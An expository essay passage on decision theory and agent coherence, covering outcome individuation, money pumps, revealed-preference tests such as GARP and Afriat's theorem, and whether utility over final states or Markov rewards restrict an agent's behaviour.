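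This also affects how we measure utilities, which come from the odds at which someone would accept a lottery. Suppose the regretful gambler's *r* is −1,000, and her utilities for $2,400 and plain nothing are 2,400 and 0. She should then be indifferent between plain nothing and a lottery with a 5/17 chance of $2,400 and a 12/17 chance of nothing-with-regret, because 5/17 × 2,400 − 12/17 × 1,000 = 0. But nothing-with-regret requires that she turned down a certain $2,400, which plain nothing rules out. We can't put both into one choice, so we can't measure *r* in the usual way. We can only infer from the choices *r* was supposed to explain that it is below −900.

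Filipović defends such preferences by noting that Savage's decision theory already depends on something similar. Savage assumes that people have preferences over *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome whatever the world is like. One such act would leave someone soaked by rain even on a dry day. So it would be unfair to reject fine individuation merely because it involves impossible options. The difference is one of degree, since somebody could make most of the comparisons between coarse outcomes but hardly any of those between fully split ones.

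Broome thinks the consequences are worse for a theory of practical rationality. A moderate Humean can keep transitivity by applying it to preferences that no choice could express, but she must then accept any pattern of *practical* preferences, as an extreme Humean does. Economists who test for utility maximization in people's purchases avoid this result by deciding in advance that the outcomes are bundles of goods.

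Other attitudes are hard to include in descriptions of outcomes. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defends people who care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst result is. Someone might take Allais's certain $2,400 because it guarantees a decent minimum, rather than to avoid regret. We could write this concern into the outcomes, as in "$2,400 from a gamble whose worst prize is nothing". But if each outcome includes a full description of the gamble that produced it, no two gambles share an outcome, so independence doesn't constrain preferences between them.

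### Whether the description comes before the theory

Mamou thinks that Broome blames decision theory for something outside its scope. According to Mamou, anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description of the problem already contains everything the agent cares about. Textbook writers who offer a choice between bets on the colour of a ball, for example, assume that we care about the money and don't find red balls prettier. Maurice may claim that this assumption holds for the description with three outcomes or for the one with four, but not for both. His preferences are irrational if he picks the first but not if he picks the second. We would need a separate theory of representation to decide which description is correct, and nobody has yet worked one out.

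He illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But they reject a programme under which 400 will die in favour of one with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both versions have the same numbers of survivors. Psychologists usually call these preferences inconsistent, which assumes that the subjects care only about how many people live and die, not about whether a programme saves people or lets them die.

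One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which preferences attach to propositions and it doesn't matter how we divide them up. In that theory the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. For Maurice,

Des(home) = Des(home and not a coward) × P(not a coward | home) + Des(home and a coward) × P(coward | home).

Suppose that staying home is worth 10 without cowardice and 1 with it, that Rome is worth 7 and mountaineering 5, and that the two ways of staying home are equally likely. Then home is worth 5.5, between Rome and mountaineering, and preferences among the three cannot be circular. But Maurice can reply that nobody offered him plain "home". When the alternative was Rome, he knew that staying home would not be cowardly, and when it was mountaineering, he knew that it would be. Jeffrey's formula constrains how the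 values of coarse and fine propositions are related, but Mamou concedes that it does not determine which of them Maurice was choosing between.

Mamou's division of labour answers the charge that moderate Humeanism is inconsistent, provided that the Humean says nothing about how people should describe their options, but it does not restore any predictive content. As Filipović observes, Herb cares whether Fiat shares appear next to Volkswagen or Renault, so a description that contains everything he cares about will treat Fiat shares in the two cases as different outcomes. Filipović thinks that any limit based on the agent's own concerns will fail in this way, because the same concerns determine both what counts as an outcome and how good it is. Whenever someone ranks A above B in one comparison and below it in another, she presumably has some reason, and that reason is enough to split A into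 two outcomes.

Others have looked for a limit outside the agent's ranking. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people want things for their properties, and that decision theory therefore needs a principle for identifying outcomes by the properties that move people. He would take this principle from our everyday understanding of one another. David Lewis appealed to how natural the properties are. A limit of this kind could exclude Herb's distinction and allow Maurice's. But Filipović's objection to Broome applies here too, if the limit is supposed to bind rational people. It would require them to treat as equal some outcomes that they do not regard as equal, and consistency alone gives them no reason to do so.

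### Money pumps and coarse outcomes

Many philosophers would give a money-pump argument as that reason, and Johan Gustafsson defends such arguments in a 2022 book. If someone's preferences run in a circle, a trader can charge them a small fee for each swap until they are back where they started, as happened to Yudkowsky's pizza eater. But a trader can do the same to Maurice even after the outcomes are split. Maurice has a mountaineering trip and pays to exchange it for Rome, then pays again to stay home. The trader now offers him the mountains, which turns home/Rome into home/mountains, and he pays a third time to avoid being a coward. He has his original trip again and has paid three fees, although his preferences over the finely described outcomes are transitive.

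Broome objects that this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer itself makes staying home worse. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that if transitivity is supposed to protect people from exploitation, it should protect them here.

If Maurice foresees the third offer, he knows that he cannot keep home/Rome and that his options are the mountains for free, Rome for one fee, home/mountains for two fees, or the mountains for three. If the fees are small, Rome for one fee is the best of these, so he stops there. Transitive preferences over finely distinguished outcomes therefore protect a chooser with enough foresight, but not one who considers each offer on its own.

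People may rarely need this protection. Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, and Filipović reports that they found no evidence of anyone being drained of money in this way.

Filipović would rather not split outcomes. He proposes that outcomes be things a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Staying home is then one outcome, and Maurice's preferences are intransitive. Filipović accepts this and denies that rationality requires transitivity in every domain. Maurice might sensibly take the first holiday that is good enough, and so never cycle through the options. Larry Temkin's view of value, in *Rethinking the Good* (2014), suggests a similar conclusion. He contrasts the view that an outcome's goodness depends only on its internal features with an "essentially comparative" view,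 on which the factors that matter can change with what we compare it to. If the second view is right, "better than" need not be transitive, so there is no need to split staying home into two outcomes.

With coarse outcomes, transitivity has content again, since it rules out both Maurice's and Herb's choices. But it is not obvious how coarse the outcomes should be. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post about a book on instrumental rationality, gives the example of Mary, who prefers apples to pears. She would still take a succulent pear over a dry apple, and however precisely we restate her preference, someone can think of a case in which she would choose the other way. Coarse outcomes may therefore misdescribe even someone with ordinary preferences.

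Filipović's rule also excludes less than it seems to, because it prevents outcomes from depending on the rejected alternatives but not on the past. 100 stolen dollars can still differ from 100 dollars received as a gift. The rule would stop Herb from splitting his Fiat shares, but the traveller could still prefer a circular itinerary through San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, because he can choose that itinerary whatever else is on offer. The rule would allow a fixed list of twitches for the same reason.

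## What economists' tests of utility maximization rule out

Economists who study shopping decide what counts as an outcome before they look at any choices. An outcome is a bundle, a list of how much of each good the shopper buys, and nothing else about the purchase matters. When outcomes are defined this way, the claim that someone maximizes a utility function can be false. Economists know exactly which purchases would make it false, and they have several ways to measure how much the claim rules out.

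### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

*GARP for Kids* traces the approach to Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 that one can study rational choice using only observable data, without mentioning utility. If a shopper buys bundle *x* when bundle *y* costs the same or less, her choice reveals that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. If *y* is cheaper, it reveals that she likes *x* more, since she could have bought *y* and had money left over.

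The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out cycles in these comparisons that include a strict preference. If each bundle in a chain from *x* to *z* is revealed at least as good as the next, then *z* cannot be revealed strictly better than *x*.

Two purchases can be enough to rule out utility maximization. In the first week, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2. A shopper buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans for $5, although 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans would have cost $4. In the second week, rice costs $2 and beans cost $1. She now buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans for $5, although her first bundle would have cost $4. A utility function fits the first purchase only if *u*(1, 2) > *u*(2, 1) and the second only if *u*(2, 1) > *u*(1, 2), so no utility function fits both.

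So a utility maximizer who always wants more must satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that GARP is all such a person must satisfy. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof. For any finite record of prices *p*ₜ and purchases *x*ₜ, these statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking without local satiation (for every bundle, a strictly better one lies arbitrarily close) rationalizes the purchases, so that each bundle bought ranks at least as high as every other affordable one.
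2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

The third statement turns the test into a set of linear inequalities that a computer can check quickly. For our shopper they require *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

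When the inequalities do have a solution, it gives us a utility function. Suppose another shopper buys 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans in the first week, and 1 of rice and 3 of beans in the second. She spends $5 each time, and her other bundle would have cost $7, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other. We can set both *u*'s to 0 and both λ's to 1, and Afriat's recipe gives

*U*(rice, beans) = min(rice + 2·beans, 2·rice + beans) − 5.

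In each week, the bundle she buys has utility 0, and no bundle she can buy for $5 has a higher utility. We built this function from her purchases, much as Shah builds one from a policy. But Shah's construction always works, whereas this one fails for the first shopper.

The theorem also yields forecasts. Suppose we have seen only the first shopper's first purchase and know that she will have $5 in the second week. If she spends it all, she can buy up to 2.5 kilos of rice. If she bought 5/3 kilos or more, she would be choosing a bundle she could have afforded in the first week and rejecting her first bundle although it is now cheaper. So GARP predicts that she will buy less than 5/3 kilos, which excludes a third of her options. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that further observations can only narrow such forecasts or leave them unchanged.

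Some restrictions on the utility function add nothing to these predictions. One is concavity, which means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the corresponding average of their utilities. By Afriat's theorem, any purchases that fit a locally non-satiated ranking also fit a concave function. Crawford and De Rock give a second example. Economists can test whether a shopper's purchases rise in proportion to her income at fixed prices. But if they assume only that purchases rise along a straight line, which need not start from zero, the assumption adds nothing to GARP unless the data contain proportional price lists. Narrowing the class of utility functions therefore improves predictions only if the removed functions could fit some behaviour that the remaining ones cannot.

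### What the test takes for granted

A constant utility function fits any purchases, so utility maximization is testable here only with a further assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out. The usual one is local non-satiation. If *y* is strictly cheaper than the bundle our shopper buys, she can also afford every bundle close enough to *y*. By local non-satiation, one of those is better than *y*. The bundle she buys is at least as good as that one, so it is strictly better than *y*.

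The test also works only if the goods and the shopper's tastes stay the same from week to week. Her purchases no longer conflict if we count rice in different weeks as different goods, or let her have a new utility function each week. Economists rule out both, but they could be wrong to do so, in which case a shopper who fails the test may still be maximizing utility.

Some studies test whether people have the same tastes. Crawford and De Rock describe one by Gross (1995), who applied the test to many Americans' purchases as if one person had made them all. The purchases failed the test, so no single utility function could explain them. Later researchers looked for the smallest number of utility functions that would explain every choice in a data set. If they had allowed a separate function for each purchase, they could have explained any data set and would have learned nothing.

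### Power and predictive success

A shopper can pass a GARP test because she maximizes utility or because her budgets gave her little chance to fail. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured this chance by calculating how often a shopper facing the budgets in the data would violate GARP if she were equally likely to pick any point on each budget line. This probability is the test's *power* against random choice.

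In the rice and beans example, a shopper who spends $5 in the first week buys between 0 and 5 kilos of rice. Her bundle would cost less than $5 at second-week prices only if it contains less than 5/3 kilos of rice, as a third of the bundles on her budget line do. By symmetry, a third of the second week's bundles would cost less than $5 at first-week prices. A shopper violates utility maximization only if both her bundles would have been cheaper in the other week, so a random shopper fails the test with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

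If she has $12 in the second week instead, the power is zero. Anything she bought in the first week would now cost at most $10, so her second bundle is always revealed better. But she could not have afforded that second bundle in the first week. Even 6 kilos of rice, the $12 bundle that costs least at the first week's prices, would have cost $6, and she had only $5. No pair of purchases could therefore form a circle. A shopper may pass the test just because she has grown richer, however erratically she chooses.

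People who don't maximize utility needn't choose uniformly at random. According to Crawford and De Rock, other economists have made the comparison with random choice more realistic by drawing the random bundles from choices that people in the data made. *Are consumers rational?* makes the comparison part of the test and does not count a shopper as maximizing utility if her data could just as well have come from random choice.

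Reinhard Selten proposed a measure that combines a theory's success with its permissiveness. Let *r* be the *hit rate*, the share of people whose behaviour fits the theory, and let *a* be the *area*, the share of all possible data that would fit it. His measure of predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*.

If we measure area by the probability that random choices pass the test, our two $5 budgets give *a* = 8/9. If 95 out of 100 shoppers pass, predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. A theory with a hit rate of 60% and an area of 10% would score 0.50, even though it is wrong about many more people. The claim that someone maximizes some utility function on complete histories has *r* = 1 and *a* = 1, so it scores 0 whatever people choose.

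Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied this measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They wanted to tell whether a high pass rate is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They concluded that the measure can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how badly people fail. Afriat's efficiency index, introduced in 1973, is based on the share of the budget that a shopper appears to waste. Our first shopper twice spent $5 when $4 would have bought a bundle that her other choice revealed to be better, so she appears to waste 20% and her index is 0.8. If we forgive waste of that size, she passes, but so do more of the shoppers who choose at random, and the test's power falls from 1/9 to 1/25. Allowing for small mistakes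 therefore means that the test rules out less behavior.

The index can also miss a violation altogether, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes. Suppose someone buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans in the first week, when 3 of rice and 1 of beans would also have cost $5. In the second week she buys 3 of rice and 1 of beans for $7, although her first basket would have cost $4. She violates GARP, but the first week's comparison counts only because the two baskets cost exactly the same that week. If we forgive even the slightest waste, that comparison no longer counts, so her index is 1.

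### Restrictiveness

Selten's area works for theories that allow a sizeable region of possible data, but many economic theories are formulas with a few adjustable parameters. If such a formula has three parameters and predicts 25 quantities, its predictions form a three-dimensional surface with zero volume in a 25-dimensional space. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) points out that Selten's area therefore rates every such formula as maximally restrictive, even one whose surface passes close to almost any data we could observe.

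Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how close it passes. They first choose a set of permissible data, using basic assumptions such as that people prefer more money to less. They draw invented data *f* at random from this set, fit the model to each draw as well as they can, and compare its error with that of a naive rule that has no adjustable parameters:

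δ(*f*) = (error of the best-fitting version of the model) / (error of the naive rule).

*Restrictiveness* is the average of δ(*f*) over the draws. It is 0 if the model can fit all permissible data perfectly, and 1 if the model never improves on the naive rule. *Completeness* is the share of the possible improvement on the naive rule that the model achieves on real data, and a good model scores high on both measures.

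They applied this to 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. The task was to predict the average sure sum that people considered as good as each gamble, and the naive rule was to predict the gamble's expected value. The main model was cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities as well as value money unevenly. The version they tested has one parameter for how people value money and two for how they distort probabilities. Setting both probability parameters to 1 reduces the model to expected utility with a simple curve for the value of money.

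| Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money, both probability parameters | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Value of money, one probability parameter | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Both probability parameters | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The full model captures 95% of the possible improvement on real data, but it also captures 71% on average on invented data, so much of its success comes from flexibility. The two models in the middle have the same number of parameters, but one is both more restrictive and more accurate, so counting parameters doesn't measure how much a model rules out. Expected utility in this form rules out a great deal, including most of what people do, so a restrictive theory can still be false.

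These figures also depend on which data count as permissible. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the requirement that people value a better gamble at least as highly as a worse one, the full model's restrictiveness rose from 0.29 to 0.35. On a different set of gambles with three prizes each, it was 0.50. Any number for how much a theory rules out depends on which set of possible behaviour is chosen and how its members are weighted.

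Einsiedler adds that economists usually have views about which parameter values are plausible, and that someone who knows the literature would use them to predict a new sample. She therefore draws the parameters from values found in earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. On her gambles, the formulas alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but the usual parameter values excluded most of what the formulas allowed. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to results below their expectations, kept 3%. So most of a theory's predictions may come from what we already know about people's utilities rather than from the claim that people have utilities.

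### The form of an empirical claim

In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2010), Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya ask what the testable part of a theory looks like in general. They start from a *language*, a list of the relations an observer can record, such as "*x* is at least as good as *y*". A data set is a finite collection of such records. A theory's empirical content is the set of its implications that a finite data set could refute.

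They prove that one can always write this content as a list of prohibitions, each stating that certain observations never occur together. Transitivity is an example. If *R* means "at least as good as" and *R̃* means "observed not to be at least as good as", it becomes

for all *x*, *y* and *z*: not (*x R y* and *y R z* and *x R̃ z*).

GARP has this form too, since it lists cycles of purchases that must not occur. The claim that a utility function exists does not have this form, and Chambers and colleagues show that it adds nothing testable to the claim that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking. For instance, someone might always want the bundle with more rice and consider beans only to break ties. If quantities can vary continuously, no utility function represents this ranking, but no finite number of choices could prove that the person lacks a utility function.

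The result also corrects a common reading of Karl Popper, on which a theory is falsifiable if it makes a universal claim, such as "all swans are white". Suppose an observer can record that *x* is at least as good as *y*, but cannot record that it isn't. Then "every *x* is at least as good as every *y*" is universal, but no record could contradict it, because failing to observe a preference is different from observing that it is absent. Whether a claim is falsifiable therefore depends on what we can record as well as on what the claim says.

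Observed choices can reveal intransitive preferences only if the same outcomes recur, as happens with bundles of rice and beans but not with Shah's complete histories. Prices make violations easier to detect, because with each purchase the shopper chooses one bundle over every other bundle she could have afforded, including many she never buys.

### Agents whose goods are not known in advance

Economists can list a shopper's goods because they already know a lot about shoppers. Nobody has such a list for a machine that does not exist yet, and leaving out even one good can mean that the test rules nothing out. Hal Varian proved in 1988 that if either the quantities or the prices of one good are missing throughout, we can always fill them in so that the data pass. Suppose our first shopper also buys songs at $1 each, two in the first week and none in the second. With the songs, her first bundle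 would cost $6 in the second week, when she spends only $5. She could not have afforded it, so her choices no longer conflict.

Economists who have data only on food get around this by assuming *separability*, which means that a shopper's preferences among foods do not depend on what else she consumes. Someone testing an unfamiliar agent could assume the same about the goods they managed to list. But the assumption can be false, and it excludes exactly the agents that made the general claim empty, because an agent that cares about its whole trajectory may want rice after one history and beans after another.

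Non-satiation is also harder to justify. People nearly always have some use for more money. But if we assume that every capable agent wants more energy or computing power, we assume part of what the argument about dangerous machines was supposed to establish.

These methods are easier to apply to an agent we can observe. We can choose a set of goods, offer them at different prices, and calculate in advance how often random choices would fail the test. If the agent passes a test that random choices usually fail, that is evidence that some stable ranking of those goods predicts its behaviour in similar choices. If the agent fails, it may have no stable ranking, or it may care about something we left off the list. Any violation can be explained afterwards by adding another good, so to tell these two cases apart we need to name the missing good and test the longer list on new choices.

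## Utility over final states and rewards summed over time

For an agent that acts over time, we can restrict utility without listing any goods. One way is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world, and not on the route or actions that led there. Another is to assign a reward to each step and add up the rewards. Both can rule out behaviour, but how much depends on what a state contains and what the rewards may depend on.

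### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell study the first restriction. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, ending at time *T*, and nothing happens by chance. At each step, the agent knows its current state and chooses the next one from those within reach. Its policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Utility *u* depends only on the state at time *T*.

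As before, every policy is optimal if *u* is constant. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if *u* is constant. For example, suppose the agent can reach every state from every other state but always stays where it is. Staying in A when it could have moved to B is optimal only if *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), and staying in B is optimal only if *u*(B) ≥ *u*(A), so *u*(A) = *u*(B). The same is true of every pair of states, so *u* must be constant.

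The general proof identifies exactly which policies have this property.

1. Work backwards from the end. Let *V*(*s*, *T*) = *u*(*s*), and at earlier times let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the largest *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1) among the states *s*′ within reach of *s*. This is the best final utility the agent can still achieve from *s*. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest *V* available.
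2. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from each of two different states, and its policy picks A from one and B from the other, arriving at time *t* in both cases. If the policy is optimal, *V*(A, *t*) ≥ *V*(B, *t*) and *V*(B, *t*) ≥ *V*(A, *t*), so the two are equal. A longer circle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, forces equality in the same way.
3. Let *F*(A, *t*) be the final state that the policy reaches from A. Since the policy is optimal, *V*(A, *t*) = *u*(*F*(A, *t*)), and likewise for B. So *u*(*F*(A, *t*)) = *u*(*F*(B, *t*)), and a conflict between choices at an early step has become a tie between final states.
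4. If such ties connect all the final states, directly or through one another, *u* is constant.
5. If they don't, put final states that must tie into the same group. The policy's choices may rank one group above another, but these rankings cannot form a circle, because step 2 would then have merged the groups. Numbering the groups in an order that respects the rankings gives a utility function that is not constant and for which the policy is optimal.

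Nobody in this proof tries to exploit the agent, so the objection that people rarely meet money pumps does not apply to it.

### Counting the policies

To see how much the theorem rules out, suppose an agent starts with a cookie, a carrot or a pizza and decides once whether to keep it or swap it for one of the others. A policy specifies which food the agent ends up with from each of the three starting points, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. Since the agent can get any food from any starting point, a policy is optimal if and only if every food it leads to has the maximum utility.

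| Different foods the policy can end with | Number of policies | Utility functions for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | Any that puts that food at the top, alone or tied |
| Two | 18 | Any that ties those two at the top |
| Three | 6 | Only constant ones |

"Always keep" is one of the last six, and so is the circle in Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, where the agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie.

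The 18 policies in the middle row survive only because we let the agent be indifferent between two foods and still choose between them in a fixed pattern. Wentworth also considers a stricter rule, under which an agent picks at random whenever its best options tie. Under that rule, an agent that never picks at random has no such ties, so only the three policies in the first row survive.

This choice matters more as the number of states grows. With ten states there are ten billion policies. Requiring a policy to maximize some non-constant function of the final state rules out fewer than one in 2,700 of them, but if we also ban ties, only ten remain.

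Extra decisions add no restrictions in this example. With two decisions there are 729 policies, and 162 are optimal only for constant utility, the same share as 6 out of 27 with one decision. Whatever the agent does first, it can still get its favourite food at the second step, so only the last decision matters. Utility over final states restricts early decisions only in worlds where a move can make some final states unreachable.

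### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires that the earlier steps carry no reward. If we can assign them any rewards, Shah's construction makes any policy optimal, using the state and time in place of the full history.

Free rewards also remove any restriction on how the agent values the states it passes through. Take arbitrary numbers *V*(*s*, *t*) and reward a move from *s* to *s*′ with

*r*(*s*, *s*′, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) − *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1).

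The reward for a move plus the value of the state it leads to now always equals *V*(*s*, *t*), so the arbitrary numbers are correct values. Wentworth concludes that coherence restricts long-range planning, while even a rock's behaviour is compatible with short-range utility. In intermediate cases, where the agent receives no reward for a stretch of time, the theorem still applies to that stretch, with the states at its end as the final states.

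An observer also needs to see more than one run to find a conflict, because any single run fits a utility function that ranks its final state highest. The observer has to know what the agent would do from different states that lead to some of the same places. Some worlds contain no such states, as Steven Byrnes points out in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. If the possible paths branch like a tree and never rejoin, only one path leads to each final state. We can then give higher utility to final states whose paths depart less often from the agent's policy, which makes that policy optimal.

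A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies this to language models. If the state is the text so far and each action appends a word or part of a word, two different texts can never become the same text. Every policy therefore counts as coherent, so the theorem makes no predictions about what the model will write.

Adding a record of the past to the state has the same effect. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and both lead to prize rooms A and B. An agent that picks A after entering at the front and B after entering at the side has conflicting preferences between the rooms. But if the state includes the door it used, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different final states, and a utility function can rank A above B for the front door and B above A for the side door. Maurice's defenders split "home" into different outcomes in the same way.

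Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. Extending it to moves with random results is easy. Uncertainty about the current state is a bigger problem, because the proof assigns a value to each state, and an agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't choose by those values. Such an agent may also want to record information in the state, which is its only memory in this setting. The theorem holds approximately for policies that make small mistakes. If a policy always comes within ε of the best achievable utility, a direct conflict between two final states means that their utilities differ by at most ε, rather than being equal.

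Another commenter objects that the theorem assumes what it should derive. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and prove that a utility function represents them, whereas this one starts by supposing that the agent maximizes utility. That is only partly fair, because step 5 builds a utility function from the policy's choices, much as Afriat's recipe builds one from a shopper's purchases. But the theorem does assume that only the final state counts. The commenter asks why we should expect a superintelligent machine to have a utility function of this restricted kind, and the proof gives no answer. (Wentworth's own answer is that an agent has to fit such a function, at least roughly, if it is to steer things far away from it in space or time.)

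### Rewarding each step

Most research on agents that learn from experience allows rewards along the way but limits what they can depend on. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to make the total as large as it can. The reward is usually *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes

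*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

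If a goal is a single way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. For any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a reward of +1 when the agent takes that action and −1 when it takes any other. This is Shah's construction in Markov form, so if we know only that an agent maximizes some Markov reward on states and actions, we can't predict what it will do the first time it enters a state.

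If an agent maximizes a Markov reward over an endless future, its best action depends only on its current state, so we can predict that it will do the same thing whenever it returns to that state, unless two actions tie. Suppose the twitching robot's state records only that the robot is switched on. If jerking left earns more than jerking right, the robot should always jerk left, so no such reward makes a mixed list of jerks better than every alternative. But if the state includes a clock, each second is a different state, and we can make any list of jerks the best one by giving a reward of 1 for each jerk that matches the list and 0 for any other.

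Rewards that depend on the state alone are more restrictive. Suppose the agent with the cookie, carrot and pizza keeps swapping forever, and its reward depends only on which food it holds. Every food remains available whatever it holds next, so it should always move to a food with the highest reward. The count for policies that depend only on the current food is therefore the same as before: six are optimal only if the reward is constant, and three can still be optimal if ties are ruled out. If the reward can also depend on the action, all 27 policies can be uniquely optimal. The agent is restricted here because its actions carry no reward of their own, and it makes no difference whether utility comes at the end or along the way.

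Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with an agent that can be in either of two rooms. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 takes it to the other room. If the reward is +1 for being in the first room and −1 for being in the second, the best policy is to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. If the actions' effects are swapped, the same policy takes the agent out of the first room and keeps it in the second, so it is optimal with the rewards reversed. But no reward on rooms makes it the best policy in both cases.

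A reward on actions could easily do this by rewarding action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. We can therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart by changing what their actions do. An agent rewarded for being in a room will change its actions to get there, while one rewarded for the actions themselves will keep taking the same actions. This is the test for goal-directedness in which we block an agent's usual route to see whether it finds another.

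### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

People who set an agent a task often have more in mind than one best policy. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their main example is easiest to follow with buttons. An agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the task is to press a different colour in the second room from the first. Let *x* be the rewards in the first room and *y* those in the second. Red then blue earns *x*(red) + γ*y*(blue), and blue then red earns *x*(blue) + γ*y*(red). Added together, these come to

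*x*(red) + *x*(blue) + γ*y*(red) + γ*y*(blue),

which is also the combined reward for the two forbidden sequences, red-red and blue-blue. Both acceptable sequences therefore can't earn more than both forbidden ones. If the acceptable sequences are both optimal, the forbidden ones must be optimal too.

A more familiar task of this kind is to cross a grid while always moving in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), but no Markov reward on grid positions makes these four better than all the others. The agent would need to know which way it went before, and it can't determine that from its position.

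Whether a suitable reward exists also depends on how strictly we interpret "acceptable". Suppose the agent with the buttons may do anything except press blue twice. If the three acceptable sequences must earn exactly the same total, then red and blue must earn the same in each room, so blue-blue earns that total too and no reward can exclude it. If the acceptable sequences only have to earn more than the forbidden one, a smaller reward for blue in both rooms is enough. A less interesting failure occurs when two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They always earn the same, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

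Abel and colleagues also show how to find a suitable reward when one exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each pair of state and action, where the weight is how often the policy is expected to produce that pair, with later occasions discounted. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. As with Afriat's inequalities, a computer can in polynomial time find a solution or show that there is none. A set of acceptable policies needs to be compared only with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. If the rewards may take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

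They used this method to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard test world had four states, three actions and randomly chosen movements between the states, which gives 81 policies. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a Markov reward could express them. In nearly every setting, it could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another. They caution that such trends may depend on the worlds they chose, but the results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples.

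A second experiment shows how similar-sounding rewards can favour different behaviour. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves, the usual reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Abel and colleagues instead designed a reward for two very cautious policies, which never step toward the fire when next to it and rely on slips to get past. A standard learning program quickly learned one of these policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward, it learned a policy close to those two but not identical to either.

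Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. By this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three large classes.

Skalse and Abate study three classes of preferences that a single reward summed over time often cannot express. The first class has several objectives. They prove that a single reward can replace these only if the combined ranking comes from a weighted sum, which rules out putting one objective strictly before another or judging a policy by its worst result on any objective. For example, if an agent repeatedly chooses between a unit of food and a unit of water, and only the smaller total counts, its best choice depends on how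 much of each it already has. The second class involves caution about risk, such as preferring a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third concerns what the agent could do, as in an instruction to always be able to return to the start, whether or not it does.

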